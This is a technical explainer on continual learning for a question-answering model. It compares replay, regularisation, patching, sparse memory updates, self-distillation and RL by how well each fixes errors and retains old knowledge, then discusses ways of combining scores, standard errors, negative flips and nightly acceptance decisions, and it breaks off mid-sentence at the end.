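The weights w(i) are all 1 in an L2 penalty and vary between parameters in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 0, and the loss on a correction is (θ − 1)². With an L2 penalty, training settles at θ = 1/(1 + λ), which is half of the way to the correction when λ = 1 and a fifth of the way when λ = 4. A model can give the right answer before its loss reaches zero, so a mild penalty may prevent only a few fixes.

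Replay adds the gradients of old examples to the update, which discourages changes that would worsen the model's performance on them. When Lin and colleagues used replay in every episode, they mixed 32 old examples with about 30 errors, so roughly half of each update came from old examples.

Editors such as GRACE protect old answers by leaving the model's original parameters unchanged, but a correction improves the answer to another question only if that question also triggers it.

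Some newer methods change the training targets. There are usually many ways to write a correct answer, and these methods favour ones close to what the model would have written anyway, so that the model has to change less.

### The 2022 results by method

Lin and colleagues compared these approaches, except editing, on BART-base. Maximally interfered replay (MIR) is like MaxLoss, but replays the stored examples whose loss rose most in the trial update. The table gives percentages for the main versions. The error-fixing rate is averaged over the run, and the other scores are final values.

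| Method | EFR | UKR | OKR | CSR | KG | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.0 | 80.3 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 45.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.4 | 66.2 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| L2 penalty | 97.2 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| EWC | 97.5 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
| Random replay | 96.7 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| MaxLoss | 96.6 | 80.7 | 91.0 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 69.6 |
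| MIR | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| MIR with L2 penalty | 96.2 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 69.9 |

The largest conflict is between learning from the stream and keeping upstream knowledge. Plain fine-tuning gained 17.7 points over the frozen model on held-out questions and lost 14.1 points on the upstream data. MIR gained 20 points and lost less than one, so most of this conflict came from the choice of training method.

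The choice of method mainly affected forgetting. Across all 14 versions in the study, upstream retention varied by 14.5 points and online retention by 13.3, while held-out accuracy varied by 4.4, the cumulative success rate by 4.0, and the error-fixing rate by 1.3.

Across the 14 versions, those with higher upstream retention also tended to have higher cumulative success, with a correlation of about 0.87. A simple trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Eleven of the versions are variants of replay, however, so this is not strong evidence of a general rule. Familiar questions in the stream explain little of the correlation, because they make up only a tenth of the queries and mostly arrive before much forgetting has happened.

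Fixing errors conflicted slightly with retention. Replaying in every episode instead of every third raised upstream retention by 2.5 to 5.7 points and lowered the error-fixing rate by less than one point.

EWC had the best final score on held-out questions but the second-lowest cumulative success rate. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay might hurt generalisation while regularisation preserves it. The evidence for this is thin, because four versions with replay finished within 0.7 points of EWC on held-out questions, and the combined method averaged 47.9% over the whole run, compared with 47.3% for EWC.

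Adding the L2 penalty to MIR raised cumulative success by 1.5 points and held-out accuracy by 1.4, with almost no change in retention. Lin and colleagues tried this combination because replay and regularisation had produced models with quite different answers to the same questions. The gains are promising but small, and differences of two or three points in retention could be noise if each score comes from a single test of 512 questions, which seems likely.

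The methods' rankings changed with the stream. The next table shows each method's lead over plain fine-tuning, in points of the overall score. A higher β makes the main unfamiliar source last longer, and a higher γ makes it more dominant. The replay methods in the table seem to be the versions that replayed every third episode, because the scores match.

| Stream | EWC | Random replay | MaxLoss | MIR |
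|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (β = 0.5, γ = 0.8) | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| γ = 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

MIR performed best on the standard stream, random replay on the two streams with a different β, and MaxLoss on the two with a different γ. Every method had its largest lead over plain fine-tuning on the standard stream, for which Lin and colleagues had tuned it. Methods with more settings may have fitted that stream more closely, or plain fine-tuning may have done unusually badly there. On the other streams, replay still beat plain fine-tuning, but EWC's advantage almost disappeared.

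### Patches and how far they reach

*Transformer-Patcher*, published in 2023, keeps corrections apart from the original parameters by placing its extra neurons in the network's last feed-forward layer. For an input q to that layer, one added neuron changes the output like this:

new output = old output + a × v, where a = Act(q · k + b)

The values k and b determine which inputs activate the patch, and an active patch adds v. The function Act is close to zero when its input is clearly negative. Training raises a on the mistake, and another term, the memory loss, lowers it on 40,000 stored inputs from other examples.

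The question-answering experiment also used BART-base, but the model answered without being given a passage. The results are averages over 20 runs, each containing about 139 errors.

| Editor | Errors fixed at once | Rewordings right | Fixes kept to the end | Training accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 68% | 43% | 86.5% |
| SERA (separate memory) | 100% | 90% | 98% | 90.6% |
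| Patches | 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Patches without memory loss | 99% | 94% | 21% | 6.9% |

Patches beat full fine-tuning on rewordings as well as on retention, so isolating the corrections did not stop them from carrying over. But the last row shows that the two goals can conflict. Training without the memory loss raised success on rewordings from 82% to 94% but lowered the share of fixes kept from 99% to 21%, because the patches had started to activate on unrelated questions. A patch that is active on almost every question will easily work on rewordings of its own question, but it will also spoil other answers.

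The method therefore needs the stored inputs, but not many of them. Cutting the memory from 40,000 examples to 5,000 lowered the fixing and retention scores only slightly and raised success on rewordings a little.

A longer test used a single stream of 5,317 questions, of which the original model got 2,766 wrong. Each editor had a different number of errors to fix, so each has its own cumulative success rate.

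| Method | Errors during the stream | Success on arrival | Fixes kept | Training accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unedited | 2,766 | 48.0% | – | 100% |
| Fine-tuning with output penalty | 2,821 | 46.9% | 14% | 93.6% |
| SERA | 3,558 | 33.1% | 97% | 72.8% |
| Patches | 2,308 | 56.6% | 97% | 91.2% |

SERA kept 97% of its fixes but would have given users 792 more wrong answers than the unedited model. Its memory probably responded to too many unrelated questions, which would also explain its high score on reworded questions.

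Patches prevented 458 errors but lost more training accuracy than fine-tuning with the penalty did. Isolation protected old answers almost perfectly over 139 errors and noticeably less well over 2,308. Accuracy on a separate test set also fell, from 23.1% to about 21.9%, while success on arrival rose. *Transformer-Patcher* attributes this to differences between the stream and the test set.

The corrections took a moderate amount of time and added moderately to the model's size. Each one took about 19 seconds on one graphics processor, and the model grew by 4.5% during the long stream. At that rate it would double in size after about 51,000 corrections, or more than four years at 30 a night. *Transformer-Patcher* recommends occasionally fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes and then removing the patches.

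### Sparse updates to a memory layer

Comparisons of forgetting are fair only when the methods have learned about the same amount, since a method such as GRACE can retain all of a model's earlier knowledge because it fixes almost none of the model's errors.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, made a comparison of this kind. (The lead author is not the Lin of the 2022 study.) They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each token looks up only 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. For each training batch, their method ranks the slots with this score:

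score(i) = (slot i's share of this batch's lookups) × log[(B + 1) ÷ (background batches that use slot i + 1)]

B is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of general text. A slot that appears in all of them scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The method trains only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main test), which the model uses heavily for the new fact and seldom for general text.

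Researchers taught a model 1,000 TriviaQA facts in sequence, using a batch of paraphrases for each. At the same level of new learning, the model's score on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

These percentages are relative to a low starting point. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary model seems to have started at about 0.14, and the model with the memory layer started somewhat higher. The advantage is large, but a bigger model with a higher starting score would be a stronger test.

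An additional experiment shows how the trade-off works within a single method. It used the two standard methods with a simpler optimiser at several learning rates. The last column is the loss on maths problems, where lower is better.

| Method and learning rate | New facts (F1) | Natural Questions (F1) | Loss on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, very low rate | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
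| Full fine-tuning, 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| LoRA, 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

With each increase in the learning rate, the model learned more new facts and forgot more old ones. At a rate of 2, both methods ruined the model. In the results at 0.56 and 0.58, where the two methods learned nearly the same amount, LoRA kept nearly twice as much of the Natural Questions score but did slightly worse on maths. Which method is better at matched learning therefore depends partly on which old ability the evaluator tests.

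Small updates alone do not explain the low forgetting. When Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues trained every slot that a batch used, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Forgetting also increased when they ranked the slots without using the background text. The method therefore needs a record of which slots old knowledge uses, but this record is only a table of counts, and training does not replay old text.

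Ordinary models have no such memory, so this method cannot be applied to them directly. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. It also found that the balance between learning and retention depended on the task and on how the method chose memory slots.

In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead look for separate regions in the existing weights. They sort instructions into six kinds of thinking, such as remembering and analysing, find the weights most sensitive to each, and update only those. The regions overlapped by less than 0.002%, and the method had the highest average score of those compared on five benchmarks. Low overlap is weak evidence that the regions have separate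 functions, because two small random selections of weights would rarely overlap either. Jiang and colleagues also caution against treating it as proof of independence.

### Self-distillation

A language model can often use a correction in its prompt before it has trained on it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability to produce a gentler training target. Their method has four steps:

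1. The model answers a question without help. In this role it is the student.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, gets the same question together with a worked example of the answer.
3. For each token the student wrote, the method compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to possible next tokens.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

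Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, trains the model to reproduce the worked example, which may be worded very differently from what the model would write. The table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Re-invoke" is extra training after SFT, meant to restore the original model's behaviour on general prompts. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then average accuracy on six older benchmarks, in per cent.

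| Method | Science questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT and re-invoke | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and forgot less than SFT on all three tasks. After training on science questions, however, the self-distilled model's score for following instructions still fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. Its average understates this drop because its programming score rose. With SFT, the instruction-following score fell to 35.3%, which accounts for more than half of SFT's total loss.

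The method also helped new facts carry further. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the SFT model answered 80% of direct questions and 80% of indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The self-distilled model answered 89% and 98%. (The paper's strict marking for direct questions requires every detail to be right, so the second figure can exceed the first.)

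These gains require about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much training time as SFT. They also depend on how well the model learns from its prompt. On the science task, self-distillation scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion.

Results for models that reason at length are less settled. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one on medical questions whose answers contained no reasoning. Self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines cases in which related methods fail in such models. A company should test self-distillation on its own model before relying on it.

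### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains on the model's own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with SFT on a robot task and, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As new-task accuracy rose, scores on older benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply in maths.

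They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. KL divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose a model gives one correct wording a probability of 0.6, another correct wording 0.2, and wrong answers 0.2. Training with a reward for correctness could remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the two correct wordings, which would then have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original would be ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Training only on the second wording would raise its probability to 1, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61. Both models would answer every question correctly, but the second would be much further from the original model.

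To test the explanation, the researchers trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured what it forgot about pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many correct solutions. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

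For the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels required the smallest change to the original model's probabilities, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. The training data therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, so the company could reduce forgetting by writing its corrections in the model's usual style.

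Two later papers support parts of this account. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple one-token model, that correct examples can cause forgetting when training also fits their style. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that SFT learned a science task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind older abilities. They also argue that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

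RL has a practical weakness in error fixing because it learns only when some of the model's attempts succeed, and the error stream consists of questions the model gets wrong. If the model finds the right answer once in 100 tries, most batches of attempts will contain nothing to reward. Self-distillation avoids this problem because the teacher sees the correction.

Researchers also disagree about how much SFT forgets. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that the difference in forgetting between SFT and other methods is much smaller when every method's settings are chosen for both new learning and retention. This is a fair objection to the self-distillation results, because Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose settings by new-task accuracy alone and tried only three learning rates. It applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared whole ranges of settings. The company should run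 each candidate method at several learning rates, then compare upstream retention among the versions that do equally well on held-out questions.

### What larger models change

Model size appears to help retention more than new learning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on sequences of classification tasks. Larger models kept old tasks more distinct in their internal representations, but their gains from a new task improved less consistently with size.

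Long training can also make a model slower to learn, which is known as loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, the smaller ones sooner. They fitted this formula to the point at which the decline began:

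T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token training periods and P is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model tested. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so changing tasks were not the only cause.

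A nightly update on 30 short passages uses perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, so the company would never reach these totals through corrections alone. Forgetting is the more immediate problem. But a model may already have lost some plasticity during pretraining. Testing several upstream models on the same first batch of corrections could show whether some learn better than others.

### Whether the trade-off is a law

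Kim and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for a general trade-off. They measured how much each model gained from training on a new task and how much of that gain it later lost. In the internal representations, models that gained more tended to lose more. The correlation between gain and later change averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model and measure. When they used the models' answers instead, the correlation averaged only −0.13 and its sign varied.

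The −0.74 correlation is partly automatic, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because accuracy right after learning enters both measures with opposite signs. The gain is (after − before) and the later change is (final − after). If all three scores were independent noise with the same variance, the correlation would still be −0.5.

They also found that much apparent forgetting was reversible. They retrained only the final layer, which chooses the answer, on data from the old tasks. This raised the average accuracy of a model given plain sequential training from 11.1% to 74.7%, compared with 96.4% for a model trained on all tasks together. For three methods that use replay or distillation, the retraining closed 96% to 99% of the gap. A question-answering model might have less to recover this way, because the tasks here introduced new labels, which makes the final layer especially unstable.

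Offline refining, the single training run on all of f0's errors in the 2022 study, is stronger evidence that the goals don't always have to trade off. It beat every nightly method on both kinds of retention and on held-out questions, so BART-base could hold the old and new knowledge together. The nightly methods' losses came from learning in small instalments with limited access to earlier material.

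Several methods have improved two or more goals at once, but each needed something extra:

| Comparison | Improvement | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| MIR with L2 penalty against plain fine-tuning | Upstream retention +13.3 points, online retention +12.3, success on arrival +4.0, held-out accuracy +3.8 | All the upstream data and past errors, a trial update every episode, and a copy of the previous weights |
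| Patches against full fine-tuning | Fixes kept +56 points, rewordings +14 | 40,000 stored examples and a model that grows with every correction |
| Sparse memory against full fine-tuning | Old-task score down 11% instead of 89%, for the same learning | A model with a memory layer and a record of which slots general text uses |
| Self-distillation against SFT, science questions | New task +4.0 points, older benchmarks +11.1 | 2.5 times the computation and a model that learns well from its prompt |

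Within one method, training the model more aggressively usually makes it learn more and forget more, as the learning-rate experiment found. A better method, more computation or access to old data can improve both learning and retention. The trade-off therefore depends mostly on the method and the resources available, at least for the amounts of learning these studies tested.

The conflict between correcting rewordings of a question and preserving the answers to neighbouring questions is harder to remove, because a single correction does not specify which other questions it should affect. For important corrections, staff can make this clearer by also training the model on a few rewordings and a few similar questions that have different answers.

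## Combining the scores and deciding whether to accept an update

Every morning the company has to turn all these scores into one decision: put the new version into service or keep the old one. Lin and colleagues summarise an update method with the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a plain average of four scores:

OEC = (UKR + OKR + CSR + KG) ÷ 4

The combined score is reported both as an average over the run and for the final model. It omits the error-fixing rate, which is not comparable across methods.

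### A lookup table that ties with fine-tuning

Suppose the company never trains its model and instead adds a table that stores every correction and returns it whenever someone repeats an old question exactly. The scores below for this system are calculated from the 2022 figures, not measured in an experiment. They assume that no incoming query repeats an earlier one.

| System | UKR | OKR | CSR | KG | OEC |
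|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 80.27 | 36.13 | 35.44 | 31.25 | 45.77 |
| Frozen model with lookup table | 80.27 | 100 | 35.44 | 31.25 | 61.74 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.21 | 77.73 | 53.48 | 48.91 | 61.58 |

The system with the table gets every past question right, because the table covers the old errors and the frozen model still answers the rest correctly. On new questions it is no better than the frozen model. Yet it ties on the OEC with plain fine-tuning, which answered about 1,150 more of the 6,400 queries correctly when they first arrived, so the OEC does not separate memorising from learning. Averaging over the whole run doesn't help, since the two systems then score 64.1 and 64.4.

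The table's advantage over the frozen model comes entirely from online retention, which is measured by re-asking the same questions that staff have corrected. An evaluator could reword these questions first, so that the table would never find a match and its OEC would fall back to about 46. The company could also run a lookup table as a second baseline alongside the frozen model, since it costs almost nothing.

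### Other ways of combining the scores

The next table applies five rules to the same final scores. The weighted average gives 30% each to cumulative success and held-out accuracy and 20% each to the two retention scores. To meet the minimums, an option must have upstream retention no more than two points below the frozen model's and held-out accuracy at least ten points above the frozen model's. The last rule drops an option if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

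| Rule | Frozen model | With lookup table | Plain fine-tuning | MIR with L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 45.8 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 69.9 |
| Geometric mean | 42.3 | 54.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Weighted average | 43.3 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Minimums | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Drop options that another beats | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |

Each rule makes an assumption about how much different mistakes matter. The plain average weights all scores equally, so a ten-point gain on held-out questions makes up for a ten-point loss on encyclopedia questions, however many users still send encyclopedia questions.

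The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Halving one score therefore cancels out doubling another, whereas in a plain average a loss cancels out a gain of the same number of points. This penalises a very low score heavily. Fang and colleagues use the geometric mean to combine reliability, generalisation and locality in model editing. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, GRACE scored 1.00, 0.02 and 1.00 on these measures, while WISE scored 0.63, 0.58 and 0.60. GRACE has the higher plain average (0.67 against 0.60) but a much lower geometric mean (0.27 against 0.60).

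The penalty is milder for the question-answering company, because even a frozen model gets a third of the held-out questions right. Adding the lookup table still raises the geometric mean by 12 points. The difficulty of each test also matters, because gaining a point on a low score raises the geometric mean more than gaining one on a high score. An evaluator who made the held-out set harder would give it more influence without meaning to.

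Explicit weights at least make the trade-off visible. In the comparison with the lookup table, fine-tuning scores higher if the two retention scores together get less than about 49.6% of the weight. The plain average gives them 50%, just above that threshold.

Minimums suit losses that no gain elsewhere can make up for, such as lost refusals. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a limit of this kind. It gives a model that answers questions about images the option of declining, and calibrates when the model declines by how many previously correct answers would be lost. The weakness of a minimum is that even a very small shortfall counts as a failure. Random replay scored 78.13% on upstream retention in the 2022 study, and would miss the limit in the table by a single question if the test had 512 questions.

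Dropping an option only when another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one requires no judgement about how much each score matters, but it may leave many options. In the 2022 study, six of the 14 update methods remain, as does the lookup table, because nothing matches its online retention. Some of these remain only because of a difference of one or two test questions.

### Adding memory and computation to the score

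Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, proposed a weighted score that includes resource use. Its seven parts, each between 0 and 1, are accuracy, remembering, improvement on old tasks, accuracy on future tasks, model size, storage of old examples, and computation.

They tested the combined score on photographs that arrived ten classes at a time. With equal weights, plain fine-tuning scored 0.514 and EWC 0.489, although EWC was much more accurate (59% against 38%) and forgot less. EWC scored lower mainly because it stores extra values for each parameter, which cut its model-size score to 0.40. Retraining from scratch on all the data reached 72% accuracy but scored only 0.513.

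When accuracy made up 40% of the weight, EWC scored 0.645 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.553. Learning without Forgetting ranked first under all three sets of weights, which is better evidence for it than a single ranking.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe the combined score as optional and dependent on context. For the company, limits on resource use probably work better: the update must finish before morning and fit on the available hardware. Adding resource use to the average would also favour the lookup table even more, since it needs no training and would hold only about 4,100 corrections by the end of the stream.

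### Which published differences are larger than the noise

All these rules treat the scores as exact, but each score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Lin and colleagues do not give the size of their retention samples in the paper or its appendix, and CMR's page *Evaluation Protocol & Analysis* has only a placeholder where the metrics should be described. The published values are consistent with tests of 512 questions, which would give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

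The final success rates may also come from one run per method, although the paper describes averages of 40 runs. Each of the 15 distinct values could come from a single stream of 6,400 queries, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 times.

Comparing two methods requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this for many pairs of language models. In a paired comparison, both models answer the same questions, so the effect of question difficulty partly cancels out. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On those benchmarks, a difference needs to be at least about twice the standard error of a single score to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

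The table applies this rule of thumb to the final scores, using the inferred test sizes. The figures in brackets are differences in points.

| Score | Likely number of questions | Difference needed | Large enough | Too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKR | 512 | 3.5 to 4 | Frozen model over plain fine-tuning (14.1) | MaxLoss over frozen model (0.4) |
| OKR | 512 | 2.5 to 3.5 | Every other update method over plain fine-tuning (at least 5.9) | MaxLoss over MIR (0.6) |
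| CSR | 6,400 | 1.2 | Plain fine-tuning over frozen model (18.0) | EWC over plain fine-tuning (0.2) |
| KG | 1,280 | 2.7 | EWC over plain fine-tuning (4.4) | EWC over MIR with L2 penalty (0.6) |
| OEC | All four tests | 1.3 | MIR with L2 penalty over EWC (4.6) | MIR with L2 penalty over MaxLoss (0.3) |

The main findings still hold. Updates help with new questions, plain fine-tuning causes forgetting, and frequent replay prevents much of that forgetting. The exact order of the best methods is not reliable, because the top five versions in the OEC ranking are within 1.3 points of each other.

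The 1.5-point gain in cumulative success from adding the L2 penalty to MIR just passes. But 14 versions make 91 pairs, and four or five of those would pass by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Variation from stream order adds uncertainty.

Standard errors can also be too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, properly correcting for repeated answers to the same item can more than triple the standard error. Several questions about one passage cause a similar problem, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It handles related questions by resampling them as a group.

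If the service generates answers with some randomness, asking each question several times and averaging the marks also makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaged marks.

### Negative flips between versions

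An update can break answers that the old model got right even when it raises average accuracy. Sheng and Lu studied six updates to open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. Five of these updates stayed within a model generation or moved to the next one, and after each of them the new model failed 10 to 17 HumanEval problems that the old model had solved. The old models had solved at most 125 problems, so each of the five updates broke at least 8% of the old model's correct solutions.

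*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks, and more flips when accuracy improved only slightly. The highest rates probably come from summarisation, where even a slight drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. A nightly update on 30 errors should change far fewer answers than a new model version does.

Papers define the rate of negative flips differently. Suppose the company keeps a regression set of 10,000 old questions, of which the current model answers 8,000 correctly. An update breaks 120 of those answers and fixes 150 others, leaving 1,970 errors. The same 120 flips then give all of these figures:

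| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate, share of all questions | 120 ÷ 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Negative flip rate, share of earlier correct answers | 120 ÷ 8,000 | 1.5% |
| Negative flip impact | 120 ÷ 1,970 | 6.1% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 7,880 ÷ 8,000 | 98.5% |
| Backward error compatibility | 1,850 ÷ 1,970 | 93.9% |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of answers the update broke by the number of all questions, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of earlier correct answers. Negative flip impact, from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), is the share of the new model's errors that the update caused. Subtracting Sheng and Lu's figure and negative flip impact from 100% gives the two compatibility measures described in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021). Reporting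 the four counts (right both times, broken, fixed, wrong both times) lets readers calculate any of these measures.

### A worked acceptance decision

In this example the update raises accuracy on the regression set from 80.0% to 80.3%. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the questions whose result changed:

z = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken) = (150 − 120) ÷ √270 ≈ 1.8

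The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the evidence for an improvement falls slightly short. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.02 points to a gain of 0.62. An unpaired comparison of the two accuracies would give only z ≈ 0.5, because it does not account for both versions agreeing on most questions.

The update fails if the company wants to prove that it improves accuracy, but passes easily if the aim is to rule out a fall of more than half a point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such bounds before testing, and the company should do the same. A non-significant result alone would not show that an update was harmless, since a small enough test could miss almost any loss.

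Neither version of the test takes into account that breaking a working answer may be worse than leaving an old error in place. Users have learned which questions the service handles well and may have stopped checking those answers. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* cites earlier work arguing that incompatible changes damage trust even when overall accuracy rises. If one broken answer does as much harm as c fixed answers do good, then:

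net benefit = 150 − 120c

The update is worthwhile only if c is below 1.25. A company that considers a broken answer twice as bad as an unfixed error (c = 2) should reject the update, even though it raises accuracy.

Some of the 120 flips may be noise. If staff retest the old model and it gets 40 answers wrong that it previously got right, the update probably caused only about 80 of the flips. Training also adds noise, since image classifiers that differ only in their random starting values can disagree on many examples. Repeating the update with another random seed would show which answers break both times.

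Staff should then read the broken answers, starting with tests with a strict limit, such as refusals. Even a perfect result on a small test leaves some doubt, because zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

On these figures alone, the company should probably hold the update back, since the gain is small and uncertain and waiting a day would do little harm. In the meantime, the lookup table that did too well on the OEC would be useful, because it gives the right answer to anyone who repeats a corrected question. Staff could retrain with more replay or a lower learning rate and compare again. A clear rise in held-out accuracy could justify accepting the update, especially if the regression set contains few of the questions that users now send.

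The company could also keep both versions running and send risky queries to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of queries, using signals such as the new model's confidence to estimate the risk. In one case, the old model repaired 29% of the negative flips and overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Two other highlighted cases showed no clear net gain, because the old model also missed some questions that the new one would have got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a live service might do worse.

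### Repeated decisions

Making this decision every night creates two further problems, the first of which is gradual decline. A rule that allows a loss of 0.2 points each night would allow a loss of six points in a month. Even if total accuracy stayed level, breaking a random 1.5% of working answers every night would break about 36% of the original ones within 30 nights, although later updates might restore some. The company should therefore compare each candidate with f0 and a version from a month ago, as well as with last night's model.

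The regression set also becomes less reliable with reuse, like any held-out set that developers use to make choices. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that accounts for this. The user writes a condition using the new model's accuracy (n), the old model's accuracy (o) and the share of predictions that changed (d). For example, n − o > 0.02 requires accuracy to rise by more than two percentage points, and d < 0.1 requires fewer than 10% of predictions to change. The system calculates how many labelled examples the test needs and alerts the user when a new set is needed.

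A simple worst-case bound requires about 46,000 examples to estimate one accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. For 32 decisions, roughly a month of nightly updates, it requires about 63,000 if developers never see the results and 157,000 if they do. Showing developers the results raises the requirement so much because 32 pass-or-fail results have 2³² possible sequences, and the guarantee has to cover every model that developers might build in response.

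With the company's 10,000 questions, the same bound guarantees an accuracy estimate only to within about two percentage points for one decision and four for a month of visible decisions. Actual errors will usually be much smaller. Renggli and colleagues reduced the number of labels required for some common conditions by a factor of up to 100. Under their approach, developers can freely use an old test set once a new one replaces it.

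### What to report and the order to read it in

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors, along with paired differences and their standard errors when comparing models. An update report could include these with the other results, in the following order:

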